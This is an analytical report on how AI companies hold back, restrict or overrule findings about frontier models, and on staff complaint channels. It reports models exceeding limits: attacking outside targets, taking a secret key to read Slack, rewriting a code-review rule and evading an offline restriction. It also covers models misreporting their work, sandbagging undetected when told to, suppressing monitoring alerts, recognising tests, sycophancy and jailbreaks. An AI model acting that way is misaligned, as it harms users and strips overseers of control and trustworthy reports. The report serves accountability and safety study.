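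AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for other people's open-source software and invented identities to deceive the developers. OpenAI included this result in its system card, so it knew of the problem when it released the model.

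AISI published a fuller study on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack (corrupting software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5, an older model, in none. The 12% in the system card presumably comes from a different set of runs. Either way, Astra behaved worse on this test than the model it had supposedly improved on.

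Both sets of results could be right, because Astra seems to respect stated limits but overreach when nobody has stated one. When AISI rewrote the instructions to put the internet more clearly out of bounds, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1–1.4%). Several of OpenAI's favourable tests begin just after the model has met a refusal or a warning, so they measure the easier case. The test with the planted target is an exception, but OpenAI cautions that two planted services are limited evidence about other tasks. Astra asked for permission in 81% of AISI's runs, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as consent.

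The models' awareness of being tested makes both results harder to interpret. Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had three days to test the model, saw this in 41% of samples at one high setting, and thought that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Transformer, a publication about AI, was concerned that Astra might behave well in order to pass. In AISI's test, Astra could instead look worse than it is, because it might attack only when it recognises that the targets are fake. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published the card.

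In another experiment described in the system card, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The company rated Astra below Critical in biology because of its test scores, and low scores are weaker evidence if a model could fake them without being noticed. The experiment does not show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to.

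OpenAI released the model anyway, because the model's alignment results had improved and OpenAI would monitor its reasoning and actions together, which is harder to evade than monitoring of reasoning alone. Accepting this risk was defensible. OpenAI also promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring ability "beyond a limit" unless it found new evidence of good behaviour. But it gave no number for that limit, so the people who approve the next model will also decide where the limit lies.

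### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

The day AISI published its study, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision. The company had planned an October launch in ChatGPT and Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it tells users about the work it has done. The model sometimes continued without asking permission or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had or had not done.

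Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A model that gives up at the first error message is annoying, but one that tries to get round every obstacle may also bypass a permission check. Training that rewards finishing a task can make a model more likely to work through errors and also more likely to bypass permission checks.

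Holding the model back fits these findings better than the other options. A filter can block a request for an exploit, but it is hard to add a safeguard that corrects a false report of completed work, because the user relies on that report to know what happened. Limiting access would not have helped much, because the model caused the problem, not its customers. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, which did better on the measures that GPT-6.1 failed, so users lost mainly some persistence on difficult tasks. In the invented chatbot example, by contrast, delay left people with a version that failed more often.

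OpenAI's decision looks right based on the little that is known. Jain's statement included no failure rates or pass mark. Outsiders cannot tell how much worse GPT-6.1 was than GPT-6 Astra, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if it had nothing else to sell.

OpenAI continued to expand what the older model could do. On 29 September, one day after the announcement, it added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about dots, always-on agents that run on that model. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra, the other model that solved Zero Energy. AISI's December test measured that model's hacking skill with its cyber safeguards off, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the problems with scope and honesty.

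### Claude Mythos Preview: chosen customers only

Several months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to an entire model with strong hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic would limit Claude Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared what the model could do in the wrong hands. No AI company had done this with a new model before.

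AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 later did so in 2 of 10, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better.

A company might restrict a model like this because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. If defenders get the model first, they can find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. This only works if they use their head start well, so the company has to choose them carefully. A handpicked list is easy to supervise, but it favours large firms over small teams, such as the two people who look after a hospital's computers. OpenAI has tried a broader system. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes plans to verify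 thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and to offer them a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less. In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar model for vetted users, even more permissive.

Limited access can therefore mean fewer safeguards for the people inside the group, which makes vetting them more important. It also makes their accounts a target. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved purpose among the risks from trusted users.

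A company that restricts a model this way also needs to decide what would justify lifting the restriction. Better safeguards would be a good reason, and so would evidence that defenders had repaired the flaws the model could find. The company might also lift it because other companies' models have become as capable, which makes the restriction less useful but does not make the model safer.

OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra widely less than five months after Anthropic announced its restriction on Mythos Preview, though most users could not use Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI's December results put both Astra models far ahead of Mythos Preview. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best ones, and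 that abilities like Astra's could reach them during 2027. So a restriction is likely to give defenders some months, and the company should plan for what happens after that.

### What outsiders can judge

In each of these decisions, the company's own assessment prompted the restriction, and the company chose the remedy. The companies worried mostly about what a model could do with tools and time, and less about what it might say. OpenAI could still sell most of Astra and all of its predecessors, and Anthropic could still sell Mythos Preview to a list of customers.

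There is some evidence that the process works. OpenAI accepted delays and high costs because of a suspicion, gave its own model the most serious rating when an outside tester's results were mixed, and published AISI's unflattering numbers beside its own. GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the strongest case, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over findings that nobody outside the company could have discovered in advance.

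Still, outsiders mostly see the cases that companies announce or journalists uncover. A process that stopped half of all unsafe releases could produce the same handful of news stories as one that stopped a twentieth of them. Microsoft's count of reviews had the same problem because it came without a count of refusals. Outsiders also don't know when OpenAI had planned to launch Astra, so they can't tell how long the delay was. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it, so a company's willingness to do so is weaker evidence of caution than it seems.

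On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain the limits of its alignment tests more fully, adding that a lack of failures does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. To reduce confusion, it also removed a chart comparing how often the models reasoned about their graders and monitors. The corrections were worthwhile, but customers who read the card on launch day saw a less cautious version.

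Companies could make this easier to judge without revealing anything useful to attackers. They could publish how many models reached a release gate in a year, and how many of those they delayed, restricted or refused. They could also state each pass mark before the test and, for Critical models, publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation alongside the chief executive's decision. OpenAI's system card says that an internal report on safeguards informed both the recommendation and the decision, so readers would learn a good deal from any difference between the two.

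### Models that stay inside the company

Holding a model back leaves it in the hands of the company that made it, which matters more as the best internal models move further ahead of public ones. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be sold safely. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also worried that executives would choose profit over safety. The report does not establish how many employees share these views, but neither company dismissed the concern. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

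Unreleased models have already caused harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Another case followed on 20 September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an OpenAI research model in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but training continued for about two and a half hours more. If the alert fell under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alarms, staff were about two hours late. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions.

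Internal use exposes fewer people to a model, but those people often give it access to more valuable systems and data. In one of OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks, the user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a rule that blocked unreviewed code from going live. Serious flags of this kind came up about once in every 1,600 tasks, a rate that would produce them regularly if thousands of employees used the model all day.

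OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them as coding agents, and then limits their use for an initial period. This internal release gate can have a lower pass mark than the public one. Vanguard quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe in both settings but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A lower bar may be reasonable for a small group in a closed environment, but it is harder to justify for a model that misreports its own work, because the staff who depend on those reports may be testing the next model. When a company holds a model back, it should therefore record a separate decision on who inside may use it, for which tasks, and who can switch it off.

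## How findings are overruled or lost

OpenAI was able to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff had tested for the right problems and people with the power to cancel a launch acted on the results. Many problems don't lead to action, sometimes because nobody tests for them and sometimes because decision-makers give more weight to better-looking numbers or choose a convenient reading of the rules. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The table lists five points at which a finding can be lost or overruled, each with a sign that an auditor could look for in the company's records.

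| Where it fails | Sign in the records |
|---|---|
| Nobody measured the problem | Staff have discussed a risk for months, but no release test covers it |
| Other evidence outweighed it | The decision cites good scores and doesn't answer the objections |
| Someone argued that a rule did not apply | The company's interpretation of the rule first appears after the result |
| The launch or test went around the review | The approval carries a later date than the first use, or covers an older version |
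| Nobody with authority acted on it | The finding has no owner, or comes back release after release |

### Never measured, then outweighed

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, trying to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one that the chatbot endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

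OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and reinforcing the ones that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when staff considered it separately, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main score, which had limited sycophancy.

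The combined model then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Could it stop a launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | OpenAI does not describe these as blocking | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels in conversation to experienced model designers | Not on its own | Some testers thought the behaviour felt "slightly off" |
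| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health; severe risks and red-teaming for frontier models | Yes, but tests of hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of real users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | OpenAI used it as evidence for launching | Users seemed to like the new version |

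None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour prohibited sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet made that work part of its release tests. Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them worried more about changes in tone and style.

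Despite a few people's unease, OpenAI launched the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The test results deserved less weight, because an A/B test measures whether people like a model, and a sycophantic model has learned to make people like it. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

An average also hides harm to small groups. OpenAI's later estimate implies that in an A/B test with 100,000 users, about 150 would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Even if all 150 switched from approving of the model to disapproving, overall approval would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, and a slight gain among everyone else would cancel that out.

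The problem is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had already released several major updates to GPT-4o, and outsiders don't know how often testers had felt that something was slightly off with a version that turned out fine. Blocking a launch whenever any tester felt uneasy would probably stop too many launches. But someone could have spent a day testing the concern with prompts in which users announce bad plans or strange beliefs, and this might well have exposed the problem. Waiting would also have inconvenienced users little, because they still had the earlier version.

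OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

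In its review of the episode, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly at each launch. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

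The public evidence that OpenAI kept this promise is patchy. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted in a brief that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent checks of them. The brief's open questions included who had approved the April update and what score a model needed for release. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard release tests only that October, after GPT-5 had launched. By November 2026, at least eight states had sued the company over harms they attribute to ChatGPT.

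The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back partly for deception, one of the problems on its 2025 list. However, it made that decision after the model did badly on internal safety tests. The harder part of the promise was to stop a launch when the scores are good and only the testers are worried, and OpenAI has not publicly described such a case.

### Argued away

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence of High ability. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and treated the model as High as a precaution.

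OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several kinds of safeguard for models rated High. Some protect against customers who misuse the model. Others protect the company's own systems from a model that deceives its developers, sabotages research or hides what it can do, which matters when staff use the model heavily. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model rated High without the second kind. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued this broke the law as well as a promise. The law, California's SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

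OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

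This reading has some logic. A model that loses track of its task after an hour would struggle to sabotage a research project, however good it is at hacking. OpenAI had also been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months and thought the results indicated a low risk of misalignment. OpenAI itself disclosed the problem with the wording, and its reviewers considered the question, so nobody bypassed the process.

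The timing and the evidence are harder to defend. In the document that accompanied the release, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was unclear and explained what it had meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. Neither did Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who also criticized the decision. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

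OpenAI also used two different standards of proof in one system card. For hacking, it assumed the model had the ability because it could not rule it out. For long-range autonomy, it relied on the model not having shown the ability, while admitting that it had no robust way to test for it. The system card also includes some evidence of autonomy. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Those experts were working with the model, so this doesn't prove that it could have done the same alone. Still, it is hard to see why OpenAI treated being unable to rule out an ability as decisive for hacking but not for autonomy.

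OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring would not have been good enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use, because it checked the model's actions only after they happened. So if the stricter reading of the framework was right, OpenAI did not meet the framework's requirements.

Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, apparently working without direction for days. Nolan returned to the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told her that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack involved later models, so it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it does show how quickly an exemption can expire when it depends on a model lacking some ability. If OpenAI had written down in February which result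 would end the exemption, it could have noticed in time. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the new models had reached Critical.

The dispute has since moved to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company committed to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and give each risk a level from one to three. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on a Fortune report, describes the Midas Project's claim in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The watchdog could not find these levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing its most severe risks, and that the newer document explains how its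 practices fit the regulations.

A company with two overlapping frameworks can more easily dismiss a finding, because it can answer a question raised under one with a result produced under the other. Capital.ro reports the Midas Project's claim that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control. A company with overlapping frameworks should at least publish a table showing which test addresses which requirement.

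xAI offers a simpler example. A week after it set its limit of 50% dishonesty on the MASK test, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports xAI's explanation that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher works with the Midas Project's findings and is not a neutral observer, but the number and the limit are both simple to compare. There may be good reasons to exempt a coding model from an honesty test. xAI could have written them into its framework a week earlier.

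A company can also overrule a finding openly, as the GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows. OpenAI's hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, single tricks that defeat one of the model's filters on a whole set of prohibited requests. Of their 21 attempts, six worked fully and 14 worked on most of the set. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build one that succeeded on roughly 78% of its test set, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks its hired testers had found should not block the release, because the filter was only one of several safeguards, and promised to fix them.

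Outsiders may disagree with that decision, but they can see what the testers found and why OpenAI went ahead. The system card doesn't give a deadline for the fixes or name the person who accepted the risk, though OpenAI may have recorded both internally.

### Bypassed

A company can also launch a product, or run a dangerous test, before the responsible reviewers have approved it. This is hard to establish from outside because companies rarely publish approval dates. Outsiders can usually see only that a safety report appeared after the product. Georgetown Law lists two examples from 2025, when OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February and its GPT-4.1 model in April before publishing a safety report on either. In both cases the reviewers may have finished on time and the editors may have been slow, so these are only signs of a possible bypass.

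Google's update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026 is a more suspicious case. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google has committed to new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations, and that these supported the launch.

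The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published separate documentation for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model, and that users had access to it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference seems plausible but rests mainly on timing. If Google did run the extra evaluations before the launch, its failure was in not disclosing them, and it could settle the matter by publishing their dates.

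The evidence of bypassing is better for ordinary product work, though it comes from anonymous interviews. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in the United States, at eight technology companies. Four described product teams that decided ethical questions themselves without consulting the ethics team. Some of this came from poor organisation, and some from product teams that resented advice about their own platform. Ethics staff sometimes had to redo the resulting fixes from scratch.

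Companies can also keep reviewers out without an outright refusal. One product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that launch dates were sometimes kept secret. Another participant could not get access to a test version that matched what customers would use, and had to write scripts to collect replies from the product itself. Under these conditions, a reviewer's findings may come too late or concern the wrong version.

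Findings may now also be lost because AI agents hide evidence of a problem before any person sees it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports, citing the state's complaint, that OpenAI discovered agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. California also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). This allegation does not establish that anyone skipped a required approval. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the company for a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

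Software can stop teams from launching without approval, the simplest kind of bypass. OpenAI's Control Room already blocks research tasks that lack permission, and a company could block unapproved launches in the same way by connecting its launch tools to its review records. The approval would have to name the exact version of the model, because teams could otherwise use an old approval for a new product.

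### Nobody with the authority to act

Some findings reach the right people and still change nothing. One reason is the results-actionability gap, where staff can't tell from a score what to fix. But often they know what to fix and lack the power to insist on it. Researchers have documented this complaint for years, mostly by interviewing people whose findings were overruled.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of another job, and 14 worked alone. Their organisations mostly acted after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. One interviewee described the usual response to a new problem as "Whose job is this?" Others tried to get attention in meetings by asking what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found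 out. The researchers presented their early results at a machine learning conference, where attendees recommended, among other things, giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto.

Ahlawat and colleagues did their interviews between February and July 2023, when many companies already had dedicated teams. Participants at the better-organised companies described required reviews before release, with named people approving each stage. But one participant from a company with well-defined guidelines was given three months to reduce the risks of a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Job titles had changed a good deal since 2019, but authority over products had apparently changed much less.

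The researchers found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Unlike measurements, fixes may delay a launch or remove a feature. One team managed to build a fairness measure into its company's A/B testing software, which showed every engineer the result. A participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another."

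When companies did fix a problem, the fix was often a quick one. One company added a list of blocked terms shortly before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. Participants from different companies said that some failures of generative AI products that dominated the news after release had been known beforehand, but nobody had prioritized fixing them.

Not all of these staff wanted more power. Nine saw their main contribution as accurate information and did not think they had the background to make the final decision. This is reasonable, since a product manager also has to weigh cost and the benefits to users. But the arrangement works only if the product manager records a decision. Otherwise the ethics team believes it has handed over the problem, when the product team thinks it has only received advice.

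Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies, and more than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and have to do their evaluations within timetables and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Leaders often push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Practitioners also described burnout, and some of their colleagues avoided the work because other jobs came with more resources. Startups had an even harder time, because few had a dedicated team and many were struggling to survive.

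This is good evidence that the complaint is widespread, but the 120 papers are not independent of one another, because many of the researchers asked similar people similar questions. All nine reviewers had written papers of the kind they were reviewing, and five of them work at Microsoft Research. The studies are also concentrated in the United States and Europe. The exact share that included American participants is uncertain, because the reviewers put it at about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. They also say that researchers have barely studied generative AI work, and they call for studies inside laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Findings from a fairness team at a social media company may not apply to a group that assesses biological weapons risks.

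### What helps a finding win

Legal arguments were the most reliable ones in the interviews. Half of the participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* chose their priorities partly by regulatory risk. One said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. A law attaches definite consequences to a vague harm, and it means someone outside the company may ask about it. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern across their studies, and that companies sometimes act on a law before it takes effect. They also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents that satisfy the regulator but don't change its products.

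Participants also succeeded by describing a harm as a product fault. Business customers don't want a chatbot that invents facts or insults people, so a team can present these as obstacles to sales. At social media companies, staff looked for fairness improvements that would keep people on the platform or increase their use of it. Some did this to avoid an argument about ethics, while others believed that a fair product was a better one.

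Both arguments miss some harms. One product manager said that if a problem carries no near-term legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Harms to small groups are also hard to get fixed, because leaders ask how many users a project will reach. When an engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, the product team objected that so little content would not affect its main targets. The self-harm finding also involves a small share of users, so an evaluator who reports only that percentage will probably lose to someone with a popular feature.

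Sympathetic executives provided staff and money, and sometimes supported a fix that the product's own managers opposed. But this support depends on particular people. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs before or after their interviews, and one said that a team's work "can be wiped out overnight". Shared targets may last longer. Some teams agreed on joint performance measures with product teams, so that both would look bad if a problem remained.

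Crises temporarily gave ethics staff unusual authority. Participants described being able to fix models quickly during elections, unrest or bad publicity. One engineer's team built a tool for such a period to distinguish types of sensitive content, and later turned it into a broader project. Companies should not rely on crises to learn, but a team that has a proposal ready when one comes may get it accepted.

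Researchers most often advise involving evaluators early. At the start of a project, an evaluator can ask for different training data or a different design, while a week before launch there may be time only for a filter. One participant had noticed that product teams nearly always thought about these problems at the end, and so recommended only fixes that were still possible by then. Others negotiated a schedule with the product team, which made essential changes before release and slower ones over the next few versions. This can work if someone checks that the later fixes happen.

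However, there is little direct evidence that early involvement changes more decisions. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who get involved early may work at companies that already take findings seriously, and interviews can't separate the effect of early involvement from the effect of the company.

Interviews are good at showing how staff understand the process and why they think they lose arguments, but they can't show how often findings change a product. Twelve of the 26 participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* indicated that they had little insight into how product teams made final decisions. The researchers did not interview the executives who made those decisions, and people may remember the arguments they lost better than the problems they quietly fixed. The researchers also recruited participants partly through personal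 networks and recommendations from other interviewees.

A company could measure how often findings are overruled or lost by recording an outcome for every severe finding: fixed before launch, accepted by a named person, postponed to a date, or no decision. Suppose a year's log had 40 severe findings, with 18 fixed, 6 accepted, 10 postponed and 6 without a decision. The board could debate whether six acceptances were too many and check how many of the ten postponed fixes arrived on time. The six without a decision would be the most worrying, because the company launched those products without anyone taking responsibility for the risk.

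## Dissent, internal audit and outside review

A board can count overruled findings only if somebody reports them, and the people best placed to report them usually work for the executives who overruled the findings. Staff can complain, auditors can inspect the process, and outside evaluators can examine the models. At OpenAI, a board committee can also halt a release under terms that two state attorneys general negotiated. Each of these checks can miss problems that another would catch.

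### Complaint channels

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, by name or anonymously. They can send a report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, staff must also be able to send it to a board member. This matters because the officer also approves releases. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. Every quarter the board hears about all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. That is a good rule, since directors might want to know if eight people complained about the same test, even if managers dismissed all eight complaints.

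The channel covers only breaches of the policy. An evaluator who thinks that the chief executive misjudged a good Risk Report has no breach to report, because the policy leaves that judgement to the chief executive. The self-harm finding would fall outside the channel altogether. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, noted that an earlier version left other misconduct to policies Anthropic had not published. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask Anthropic informally whether something might be a breach.

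OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader. It covers misconduct and "AI safety concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, gaps in launch processes and weak safeguards against known misuse, so the self-harm finding would qualify. OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions. Staff can also go to its Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024.

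When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. When someone raises a safety concern, Compliance asks subject experts whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It may then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not regard this process as a formal investigation.

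This process could help if a finding never reached the Safety Advisory Group, but it probably wouldn't if the group read the finding and rejected it. That limit makes some sense, because a Compliance team that reopened every technical dispute would become a second review body with less expertise. It also means that an employee who believes a decision was wrong may learn only that the right people made it, without getting the decision itself reconsidered.

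AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier company had published. At that time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none. OpenAI had fully or partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though it said its revision was under way before AIWI sent them. But AIWI found that the policy had no appeal process, no commitment to regular reports to the board and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, though OpenAI may do some of this without writing it down.

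### What the law protects

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid retaliation, but a company's promise is often hard to enforce. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time, and AIWI warns that the contract may override the promise. An employee who loses a job after complaining therefore usually needs a law that protects them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported, and it forbids retaliation. Staff can also report a breach of the law or a potentially catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general. The law protects employees responsible for critical safety risks, although OpenAI seems to open its channel to everyone. People who raise safety concerns outside California may have no specific protection. As of January 2026, Congress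 had not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

Federal securities law has a different gap. The Dodd-Frank Act forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but the Supreme Court ruled in the Digital Realty case that this protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Someone who raises a problem internally first, as companies usually advise, has no protection under that provision. AIWI also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier, since most people presumably tell their employer first. AIWI's advice to see a lawyer before escalating a serious concern still seems sound.

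According to the country rules in OpenAI's policy, European law extends protection to contractors, former staff and job applicants. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if earlier reports led to no action or if the danger to the public is imminent.

Most of these rules concern reports to an employer or a government body. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is neither, so an employee probably needs the company's permission to take a finding to METR.

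### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had warned that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand or control. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

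The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help read the logs of the break-in. Korbak messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI began a leak investigation in September, after a news site reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. The company dismissed all three about a week later.

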